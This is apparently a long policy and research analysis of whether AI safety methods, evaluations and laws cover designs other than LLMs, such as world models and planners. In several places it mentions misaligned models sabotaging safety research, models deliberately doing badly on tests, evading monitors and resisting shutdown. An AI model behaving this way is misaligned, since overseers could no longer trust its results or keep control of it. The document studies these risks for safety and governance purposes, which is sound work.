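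**Chain-of-thought methods** would carry over worst to planners, which may produce no written reasoning, and these methods are already losing some of their value for LLMs. Researchers might still be able to adapt one technique, which tests which steps in an LLM's reasoning matter by replacing a sentence, letting the model continue and checking whether its answer changes. With a planner, they could alter one predicted state and run the search again. If the plan changed, they would know that it depended on that prediction, although they would not get a reason in words.

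LLMs could also help directly to make other systems safe, by writing the code to repeat old experiments on a new system or by monitoring its behaviour. Google DeepMind's plan relies on a similar process, which it calls bootstrapping, in which already aligned AI systems help to align the next ones. Using LLMs this way works only if they are trustworthy. A misaligned LLM could sabotage the research, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that sabotage of new research would be hard to detect. A helpful LLM would also speed up building the new system, which might leave less time to make it safe.

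A change of paradigm could also remove some unplanned advantages of LLMs. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, a forum post, points out that LLMs learn to speak long before they are capable enough to take over, so researchers can question them and even ask for their help while they are still weak. Researchers could not do this with a planner that became highly capable before it learned any language.

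### Tests for a system without language

A system can take a test only if it has suitable inputs and outputs. Many dangerous-capability evaluations are designed for systems that can read and write. The table covers a planner that controls a robot and does not use language. The alternatives in the last column are suggestions, not existing tests.

| Danger | Typical test of an LLM | What a planner without language could do |
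|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Answer written questions about laboratory work | Carry out harmless laboratory procedures of similar difficulty |
| Cyberattacks | Break into practice computer systems | Take the same test, but only if it can operate a computer |
| Manipulation | Persuade people in conversation | Try to influence where people go or what they do through its movements |
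| Loss of control | Evade monitors or sabotage a task | Face cameras, locked doors and off switches in a simulated building |

A planner that cannot take a test may still have the ability the test is meant to detect. For example, a planner that controls a laboratory robot might be able to grow a microbe without being able to name it, so a score of zero on a written exam would be falsely reassuring. But a robot arm that can only put cups on shelves is no threat to a computer network, so designing a hacking test for it would waste effort.

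Testers could avoid both mistakes by first establishing what a system can represent and affect. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, an earlier paper by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, provides a possible starting point. It distinguishes systems that have no model of the world from those that can model their surroundings, their own bodies, other agents or their own minds. A robot that can model people may be better at keeping out of their way, but also at deceiving them. One that can model itself may be able to plan changes to its own goals or behaviour. These characteristics can appear in several paradigms, so testers who based their tests on them would not have to start again with each new design.

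Testing each system alone would still miss dangers that arise when engineers combine them. Suppose an LLM can describe a dangerous laboratory procedure but can't operate equipment, and a planner can operate the equipment but lacks the instructions. Each might pass its own evaluation, but together they could carry out the procedure, so evaluators would have to test the combination before a company released it.

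### Depth or readiness

It's reasonable for safety researchers to concentrate on the systems people use most. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defends the focus on LLMs on the grounds that they are the most generally capable models, developers are building AI agents around them, and something similar may direct future robots. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also warn against dividing safety work according to how many researchers study each paradigm, because the importance of a safety problem depends more on how widely people use the systems. A uniform field also helps because a method one team develops for an LLM will often work on another company's LLM within weeks.

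But researchers who concentrate on one dominant paradigm may still not examine it thoroughly. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 85 papers on the security of LLM agents. About 66% dealt with the perception layer, where an agent takes in information and attackers can reach it, and under 5% with the action layer, where the agent does things. Only 3.5% studied agents that run code.

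How much a change of paradigm would hurt depends largely on its speed. If LLMs gradually acquire new components over several years of hybrid systems, safety researchers could adapt their methods piece by piece. If a new design overtook LLMs within two years, a five-year delay in safety research would leave it largely unexamined when it mattered most. In its plan, Google DeepMind considers such a change unlikely in the near future because the current paradigm has a large lead in expertise and investment, and no mature alternative shows similar promise. These are reasons to expect less need for preparation, but they also mean that few people will have prepared if the forecast is wrong.

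The amount of safety work that carries over matters as much as the speed. In the earlier hypothetical example of divided safety work, the risk that at least one approach would fail was about seven times as high if nothing carried over as if everything did. The transfer argument suggests that the real amount is somewhere in between. Most testing software and experimental designs would carry over, as would some interpretability methods, but little of the work on written reasoning would. No experiment has yet measured the amount.

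Even methods that could carry over may spread slowly if researchers do not work together. Roytburg and Miller found that over 80% of collaborations in their data stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, although both fields study how to prevent AI from doing harm. If researchers who work on LLMs and those who work on safe robots were similarly divided, each group would have to rediscover what the other knows.

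A small amount of work on other paradigms could reduce this uncertainty without taking much effort away from research on LLMs. Five per cent of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted for 2025 would be about 64 papers, nearly twice as many as they counted for all of 2020. Researchers could train sparse autoencoders on V-JEPA 2, or repeat the reward-hacking experiments with a small planner. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, has already funded one such project, *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, in which Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk set out to map the dangers of many approaches, including brain-inspired AI.

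Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend an even easier step, which is for every safety paper to state which techniques and artefacts its results cover and which they exclude. Writing that statement would at least make a team consider whether its method needs a system that can read text.

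## Which approaches laws and company safety rules cover

The European Union (EU) and three American states have passed laws that require companies to look for dangers in their own AI systems. The definitions in these laws don't mention LLMs or world models. The laws apply mainly to models trained with an enormous amount of computing power, and under the EU's guidelines, coverage also depends partly on whether a model produces language. A capable world model could therefore be exempt from requirements that apply to a less dangerous LLM.

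### The European Union's two levels

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duty for companies that offer broadly useful models. The first applies to every "general-purpose AI model". Article 3(63), quoted in full in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), defines this as a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition exempts models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. *Recital 97*, in the explanatory text that opens the Act, calls for a definition based on how a model functions, so a model's architecture shouldn't matter.

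Generality is hard to measure, and in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a rougher test. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. The draft guidelines had set the compute threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

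A model that passes the test may still be too narrow to count. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of one that only transcribes speech. A model that falls short may still count if it is general enough. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

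A world model that generates video from a written description could match the list of outputs. One that predicts video from a robot's commands would not, because its input isn't text, and neither would a JEPA, which produces only abstract representations. Technology's Legal Edge lists weather modelling as outside the rules, and weather models, like world models, predict how an environment will change.

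A company whose model passes the test has few safety duties. It must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The duty to look for catastrophic dangers applies only at the second level, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission says this risk includes loss of control. Companies at this level must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

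A general-purpose model reaches the second level if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, 2025). The company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. But the presumption and designation apply only to general-purpose models. If the Commission decided that a powerful planner was not one, the planner would stay outside the second level no matter how much compute its training had used. It might still fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which depend on what a system is used for.

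### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as following the same template, and the statutes share their main definitions almost word for word.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many different tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Whoever trains one is a frontier developer, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

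Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, of whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework.

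The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. LeCun's academic work at New York University would therefore be exempt even if it reached 10^26 operations.

The three laws define catastrophic risk far more broadly than mass death or extinction. It is enough that a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But the harm has to come about in one of three ways:

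- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

These routes suit an LLM agent better than a planner that runs machinery. Suppose a planner controls a chemical plant, its world model underestimates the pressure in a tank, and the resulting explosion kills 60 people. A human operator who made the same mistake might be guilty of negligence, but not of murder. The planner also remained under its user's control, so the accident might not count as a catastrophic risk. The same gap would exist if an LLM ran the plant, but mistaken predictions about physical events are a more central danger for world models.

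A federal law might not change much about which approaches are covered. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would also cover only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers, which could prevent a state from extending its own law to models trained with less compute. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting stronger state laws stand.

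### One world model under each rule

V-JEPA 2, the world model that robot arms have used for planning, shows how the tests work. It has about 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula reproduces one of the Commission's own examples, which PPC Land describes. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

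Video has no words, so its tokens are small blocks of the picture. Suppose V-JEPA 2 sees four frames per second, each 256 pixels square, and that a token covers 16 by 16 pixels in two successive frames. Each second of video then contains 512 tokens, and a million hours contain about 1.8 trillion. One pass through them would take

6 × (1.2 × 10^9) × (1.8 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

This figure is rough because Meta may have used some clips many times and others not at all, and higher resolution means more tokens. A JEPA also trains differently from an LLM, hiding part of each clip from one encoder while a second copy processes the whole clip. If the true figure were eight times higher, V-JEPA 2 would reach the EU's lowest threshold but still be far below the others.

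| Test | Result for V-JEPA 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model: over 10^23 FLOP | Not met | About 13% of the threshold |
| EU, general-purpose model: language, or images or video from text | Not met | It produces abstract representations |
| EU, presumed systemic risk: over 10^25 FLOP | Not met | About 1/750 of the threshold |
| California, New York and Illinois, frontier model: over 10^26 operations | Not met | About 1/7,500 of the threshold |
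| The same states, large developer: revenue over $500 million | Met by Meta, but probably not by a start-up | It matters only if the developer also trains a frontier model |

The EU result is less certain than it appears in the table. V-JEPA 2 exceeds the compute figure in the European Commission's draft, though it would still have failed the test of outputs. The Commission also quotes recital 98 of the Act, under which a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale. Self-supervision means learning from the data itself, without human labels, as V-JEPA 2 does. A lawyer could use the recital to argue that V-JEPA 2 is a general-purpose model and the guidelines to argue that it is not. Classifying it as general-purpose would bring duties about documentation and copyright, but no duty to assess catastrophic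 risk.

Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue builds a world model of the same kind with 10,000 times as much compute, or 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the model is broad enough to be a foundation model, the three states will treat it as a frontier model, but the start-up will have too little revenue to be a large developer. It will have to publish which languages the model supports, even though a world model presumably supports none. It won't have to publish whether it has assessed the model for catastrophic risk. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a start-up could spend billions of dollars on training and still be exempt from the main safety duties.

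In the EU, the same model would exceed both compute thresholds but fail the test of outputs, so the Commission would have to show that the model was general enough to be covered anyway. If Meta built the model instead, the American exemption for low revenue would no longer apply, but the Commission would still have to make that case in the EU.

Connecting a world model to an LLM could reverse the EU result. Suppose engineers join V-JEPA 2 to an LLM with eight billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, so that the combined model can answer questions about a video. Training the LLM alone takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the combined model produces language. It would therefore meet the EU test because of its LLM, even if the world model posed the greater physical danger.

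Thresholds can also miss the step that makes a model more dangerous. V-JEPA 2 became useful for controlling robots after further training on fewer than 62 hours of robot video, less than 0.01% of the length of the internet video it was first trained on. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could turn a model that only processes video into one that plans actions without coming close to that limit.

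### The companies' own rules

The state laws leave it to large developers to define dangerous capabilities and decide what to do about them. Several companies had written frameworks for doing this before any law required it, and their categories overlap. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation, and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers chemical and biological weapons and AI that could automate research.

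None of these categories depends on architecture. A planner that could help someone make a virus would be as relevant to these categories as an LLM with the same ability. The safeguards depend more on architecture. For example, Google DeepMind suggests monitoring the explicit reasoning of a model that might deceive people, such as its chain of thought, but a planner may not produce any explicit reasoning.

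A framework binds only the company that wrote it, and the state laws require it to cover only frontier models. If Google trained a planner with a thousandth of the compute of its largest LLM, Google could choose to include the planner in its framework, but the laws would not require it to.

Smaller companies have even more freedom. The state laws would require AMI Labs to write a framework only if it trained a frontier model and had over $500 million in revenue. The same is true of World Labs, a start-up whose models generate three-dimensional scenes. An insurer or customer might demand a framework sooner, particularly for robots that work near people.

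### What compute thresholds spare and what they miss

There are good reasons to use compute. A company can estimate it before training starts, so it knows whether the law will apply. Outsiders can check the figure against the number of chips and the time they ran. Among LLMs, more compute has generally meant more capability. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and most of these companies' models are probably harmless.

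Exempting small projects also protects the diversity of the field. Suppose a full set of risk assessments and audits costs $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but it could be half the budget of a team trying out a new design. If every such team had to pay, the main effect might be to eliminate alternatives to LLMs, including some that might have turned out safer.

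But lawmakers chose these thresholds with today's models in mind, and the relation between compute and danger may differ in another paradigm. If a planner learned more from each hour of video than an LLM learns from the equivalent amount of text, it could be dangerous long before it reached 10^26 operations. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that this might require another law.

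Growth in LLMs could make the problem worse. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU's lower threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it.

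Raising the compute threshold so that it again covers only the most advanced LLMs would exempt older and weaker ones, but it would also make it easier for a dangerous system of another kind to fall below the threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model to keep up with the most advanced AI. A single compute threshold cannot track the most advanced AI well across two paradigms that need very different amounts of compute.

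### Triggers based on capability

The usual alternative is to base the duties on what a system can do. A law could apply to any model that can plan a cyberattack, operate a biology laboratory or keep itself running when people try to switch it off, whatever its design and cost. The EU takes this approach in part, because it can designate models below its threshold. A federal executive order also does so in part. According to Crowell & Moring, the order sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models that has no compute threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers.

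The EU's version compares a model with "the most advanced models", which works best when both can take the same tests. A planner that runs chemical plants might fail every language test and still be more dangerous than any chatbot in that setting. The Commission could also designate the planner only if it were a general-purpose model. A law that listed dangerous abilities would avoid the comparison, but someone would have to keep the list up to date.

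Timing is harder to fix, because a company can calculate its training compute in advance but learns what a model can do only by building and testing it, when the danger may already exist. A company that will face expensive duties if it finds a dangerous ability also has a reason not to look hard for one, and some models can deliberately do badly in tests. SB 53 instructs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify, and compute meets both criteria better than capability does.

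Lawmakers could keep the compute threshold and add a short questionnaire for smaller projects. The questions would cover whether the system can act without approval for each step, whether it can operate a computer or laboratory equipment, and how far ahead it plans. Of these smaller projects, only those with worrying answers would need a full evaluation. For illustration, suppose there are 1,000 small projects, two of them dangerous, and the questionnaire flags 90% of dangerous projects and 5% of harmless ones. On average, it would flag about 52 projects, fewer than two of them dangerous. If a full evaluation cost $200,000, evaluating the flagged projects would cost about $10 million, compared with $200 million for all 1,000.

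Most of the projects that paid for an evaluation would still be harmless, so a government that wanted to protect small teams might have to pay for their evaluations. The questionnaire would also depend on developers understanding their own systems and answering truthfully. For example, a team that gave a planner a new kind of control might not know how far ahead the planner could plan until someone tested it.

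## How money, computing power and capability are concentrated

Lawmakers exempt small teams partly because they expect the most capable AI to come from a few rich companies, as it has so far. The distribution of money and computing power matters for catastrophic risk because it affects how many developers someone would have to watch and how fast a rival to LLMs could grow if it worked.

### One start-up and four giants

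LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) puts its value at $3.5 billion before the investment, which implies that the investors received about 23% of the company. One of them is Nvidia, whose chips also train LLMs, so it can profit whichever approach succeeds.

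In spring 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest about $725 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, they would spend as much in about twelve hours as AMI Labs raised.

The comparison is rough because it sets one funding round against a year's total investment. AMI Labs has to pay for staff and computing time out of its funding, probably for several years. The $725 billion is for buildings and equipment, much of which runs search engines, online shops and other companies' software. The four companies can also use the equipment for world models. But the figure leaves out researchers' salaries and whatever OpenAI and Anthropic spend themselves.

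AI research includes a variety of approaches, but there is very little balance in how money is divided among them. Suppose only a tenth of the $725 billion pays for developing LLMs, and AMI Labs spends its money over three years. World models would then receive about 0.5% of the combined total. Stirling's measure of diversity is highest for two approaches when their shares are equal, and this split gives about 2% of that maximum. If ten start-ups each had as much money as AMI Labs, the result would be about 17% of the maximum.

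### What researchers expect from scaling

Many researchers doubt that this spending will lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research, and 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who contributed to the report, criticised the vast investments in scaling, according to TechSpot.

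Two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities, and all respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, which learns by acting through a body such as a robot's (AAAI, 2025). The 76% may likewise reflect only the views of people interested in AGI. The survey also predates the models of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

Safety specialists seem more willing to bet on LLMs. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly an LLM with improvements, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven thought LLMs deserved the attention regardless of how likely they were to reach human level, because nobody can yet study a system from a future paradigm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guesses that over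 95% of people working on AI safety and governance focus on LLMs. He says many of them accept that a new paradigm is possible but answer every other question as if none were coming.

Daniel Filan, one of McLean's interviewees, recalled that people once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo because it was the exciting system at the time. The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) describes the same habit over a longer period. Each dominant paradigm seems final, and its predecessors seem like mere preparation for it, until another replaces it.

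Spending can stay concentrated on LLMs even if most researchers doubt that they will lead to AGI. An LLM that falls well short of AGI can still earn money, and university researchers don't control companies' budgets. The doubters may also disagree about what to build instead, which would leave investors without a clear alternative. The AAAI's question covered all current approaches, so the 76% who were doubtful may have no more faith in JEPA than in LLMs. Over 60% of respondents thought a system with humanlike reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, and JEPA is not.

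### Why effort bunches

LLMs offer investors an unusually predictable return on computing power. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, trace the industry's habit of building ever-larger single models to scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. In a widely used form, the average error in predicting the next token is

E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

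where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers estimate the other five numbers from experiments. A company can fit the formula to small models and forecast how well a large one will predict text before paying for it. Someone who proposes a new architecture usually has no such curve to show investors.

Investors can use scaling laws to forecast a model's prediction error, but not whether the model will be able to run a company or a power station. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accepts that scaling laws have been remarkably consistent within deep learning, but describes whether scaling is enough to reach AGI as arguably the central disagreement in forecasting it.

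Hardware also limits which approaches researchers can pursue. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) cites Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which an approach wins because it suits the available chips, as deep learning did. Chip makers have since had a strong incentive to design for deep learning. A researcher whose method needs a different kind of chip must persuade someone to build that chip before anyone can test the method at scale.

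Benchmarks have a similar effect. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that topping a leaderboard brings a company press coverage, investment, staff and customers. One benchmark covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, but it cannot evaluate a planner that controls a robot. Adding benchmarks may not help much. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical even of benchmarks designed to counter uniformity, because developers end up competing for the top score on those too.

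Researchers go where the money and equipment are. AAAI observes that the scale and cost of the leading models keep universities from developing them. A doctoral student who wants a job at a large laboratory has good reason to work on LLMs, and a few years later that student reviews papers and grant applications. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention the gatekeeping that can result, and note that deep learning itself was neglected for decades while industry invested in expert systems.

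A small initial advantage can grow large in this way. Suppose that two approaches are equally good but one starts with 60% of the money, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. In every funding round investors favour the leader a little more than its size warrants, so that a ratio of r becomes r^1.5. After t rounds the ratio is

1.5^(1.5^t),

and after five rounds the leader has 96% of the money. If investors instead looked for neglected ideas, so that r became r^0.5, the shares would be almost equal after five rounds. Kitcher's ambitious chemists behave in this second way because they expect a crowded method to reward each extra worker less. AI investors may expect the opposite, since a larger LLM has usually been a better one.

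### Two arguments for pluralism

Singer and Garzino Demo want developers to build diverse teams of AI agents instead of one supremely capable model. They expect three benefits, the first of which is that a diverse group considers more possible solutions. They cite Hong and Page's result that groups with varied methods can outperform groups of experts on hard problems, because one member can continue where another gets stuck. One of their examples is the discovery of DNA's structure, in which James Watson and Francis Crick built their model using constraints revealed by Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data. This discovery needed both X-ray work and model building, whereas Kitcher's imaginary chemists had to hope that one of the two methods would succeed.

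The second benefit is that diverse groups take longer to settle on a misleading answer, as in Zollman's simulations. The third is a division of labour, since it is hard for one researcher or model to be both careful and speculative. In a diverse group, careful members keep the group accurate and speculative ones find new ideas.

These benefits come from teams of agents that may all be transformer-based LLMs, so the paper is mainly an argument for diversity within one paradigm. It is also an argument about capability, since Singer and Garzino Demo are optimistic about building AI that surpasses people in every field and see diverse teams as a better way to build it. If they are right, diversity could lead to a dangerous system sooner, and a team of agents would be harder to supervise than one model. Theirs would be an argument about safety only if the team were searching for flaws in AI systems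 and people decided what to do about its findings.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue several approaches to several specific goals, and to stop treating AGI as the field's unifying goal. They argue that the term gives a false impression of agreement, since researchers define it differently. They also argue that luck and commercial incentives can lead a field to adopt goals with little merit. Their proposal would allow more variety than a contest between LLMs and world models to reach AGI first. A laboratory could aim to predict protein structures, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold, without building a general agent.

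This second kind of pluralism is more directly connected to catastrophic risk. If researchers replaced some general agents with narrow tools, fewer systems could plan to evade human control, whatever paradigm the tools belonged to. But narrow tools can still be dangerous. According to AAAI's report, researchers reversed a single sign in a system meant to avoid toxic molecules, and it designed them instead. Companies also stand to gain less from narrow tools than from a system that could do any job, which limits how many will choose the tools voluntarily.

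Klinger and colleagues make a more cautious case for keeping several approaches alive until people know more about their merits and dangers. That supports funding small experiments with many designs, but it gives no reason to build all of them at full scale, which is when the risk that at least one of them fails would rise.

### Few developers are easier to bind

An expensive paradigm has one clear advantage for safety. If only a handful of companies can afford to build the most capable models, a government knows whom to inspect, and the companies can negotiate with each other. Suppose developers agree not to build a certain kind of system, and each independently keeps the agreement with the same probability. The chance that all of them keep it falls quickly as their number grows.

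| Number of developers | Each keeps the agreement with 95% probability | Each keeps it with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

A developer who sees another break the agreement is likely to follow, so real decisions would not be independent. This makes an agreement among many developers even more likely to collapse once one of them breaks it.

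Events in September 2026 partly tested this argument. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

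On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

Six companies signed a common text within three weeks of Amodei's essay, which would have been much harder with sixty. They agreed on inspection, which is a fairly small burden, but not on a slower pace, because that could make one of them lose its lead. Having few developers seems to make agreement easier, but still not easy. The six also did not include AMI Labs or any Chinese developer, and a company outside an agreement gains most when those inside it slow down.

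A successful second paradigm would add more such outsiders. A start-up that had spent years behind the LLM companies would find it especially hard to accept a pause just as its own method began to work. Other researchers would probably not press it to pause, since 70% of respondents to the AAAI survey opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place.

### The dangers of a few firms on one track

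The same concentration lets a few executives make decisions that affect everyone. If one of them releases a dangerous system, no comparable system may exist outside a small group of rivals, and independent researchers may lack the computing power to check the company's claims. AAAI says that universities have a natural role in safety research because they don't answer to shareholders, but asks whether they would need much larger computing budgets to do it. Although most respondents to its survey opposed a pause, 82% thought the public should control any AGI that private companies develop.

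Companies that share a paradigm can also measure each other's progress closely. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and a thorough safety evaluation takes three months. The leader can see from public benchmarks that it would lose first place by waiting, so it has a strong reason to cut the evaluation short. If its nearest rival were building robots that plan with world models, the two products might serve different customers, and a two-month lead would matter less.

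Competition would ease only while the companies served separate markets. Once both approaches produced systems that could do most kinds of work, the companies would compete again, and they would find it harder to tell who was ahead. An LLM company that could not judge how close a world-model company was might assume it was very close and rush. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, and the answer may change as the approaches mature.

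Concentration also affects the number of points of failure. A commenter on Byrnes's post wrote that an AI with a decisive advantage over everyone else would be a single point of failure but also a single point of success, and that a world with hundreds of points of failure could be much worse. This is Nardo's any-one-fails argument applied to owners instead of designs. It assumes that the single developer can be made careful. A developer without rivals may have less reason to hurry, but it may also have nobody able to correct it.

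### A sudden jump from a cheaper design

A second paradigm would be most worrying if it needed very little computing power. Byrnes expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to come from what he calls brain-like AGI, not from LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the human brain shows there is a simple and very powerful way of learning that AI researchers have not found. He says the cortex is more or less a uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and the design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design.

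He expects small groups to get there by experimenting with toy models and publishing papers that few people notice. Once they understand the main idea, they can draw on perhaps 100,000 neuroscience papers for the details. He guesses that human-level AI running at human speed would need about one consumer gaming chip, even for training. A system might then go from unimpressive to superhuman before governments, companies or safety researchers had adjusted. One reader concluded that today's approach to AI governance would then fail, and that people would have to solve alignment before anyone built such a system.

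The figures in the discussion show what is at stake. One commenter estimates that a person's brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and that this much computing now costs about $200,000. That is 0.3% of the threshold in the American state laws, and AMI Labs' funding round could pay for about 5,000 such runs. Suppose a gaming chip performs 10^14 operations per second. One chip would need

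(3 × 10^23)/10^14 = 3 × 10^9 seconds,

or about 95 years. So Byrnes's guess requires an algorithm that learns from fewer operations than the commenter's estimate, or a much faster chip. But a laboratory would not need to wait for one chip. Ten thousand of them working together without losses would finish in three and a half days.

Critics have disputed nearly every step of this argument. Perhaps the oldest objection is that if a much more powerful approach existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare for technologies with huge profits at stake, but gives a few examples of ideas that could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. The suitcase example shows that people overlook simple ideas, although far fewer people were looking for a better suitcase than are now looking for better AI.

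Other readers think he underestimates the role of computing power. Several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, perform about as well as it does but not much better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that these alternatives might be limited by the approach they all share, in which case their performance isn't evidence about a truly different one. Another objection is that the brain's algorithm may be far more complicated than the genome suggests, because cells and tissues add details as the brain develops.

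Commenters also disagree about warning signs. One hopes that a brain-like system would learn badly before it learned well, so that people would see it improve and grasp the danger. Another expects a slower transition, over roughly six months to a few years, even if LLMs do not lead to AGI. The world may also be better defended by then. If LLMs have already spent years attacking computers, the computers' owners will have fixed many of the vulnerabilities that a new system could use, or criminals will already have taken over the weak machines.

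Another commenter argued that people expect AGI soon only because LLMs have been so successful. This commenter would be relieved if LLMs fell short of AGI, because neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm. The commenter who gave the $200,000 figure replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford many experiments at the scale of a human lifetime, but would not put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25% on those grounds alone.

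Byrnes's conclusion depends on several uncertain claims all being true, so it is better treated as a possibility than as a forecast, but it still affects the value of diversity. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a cheap and dangerous design is within reach, and that extra funding for new paradigms raises the chance of finding it within ten years, if it exists, from 30% to 50%. The funding then adds two percentage points to the chance of a sudden jump. Someone who thinks such a design almost certainly exists would estimate an increase of nearly 20 points, and would want far more evidence of safety before funding the search. Searching in parallel may also bring the discovery forward, which leaves less time to prepare.

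World models may not be a design that a small group could build cheaply. V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of video, and AMI Labs, which is developing world models, has a billion dollars. But Byrnes counts AMI Labs among the companies building the systems he fears, and an expensive design can become cheap once researchers understand which parts of it matter.

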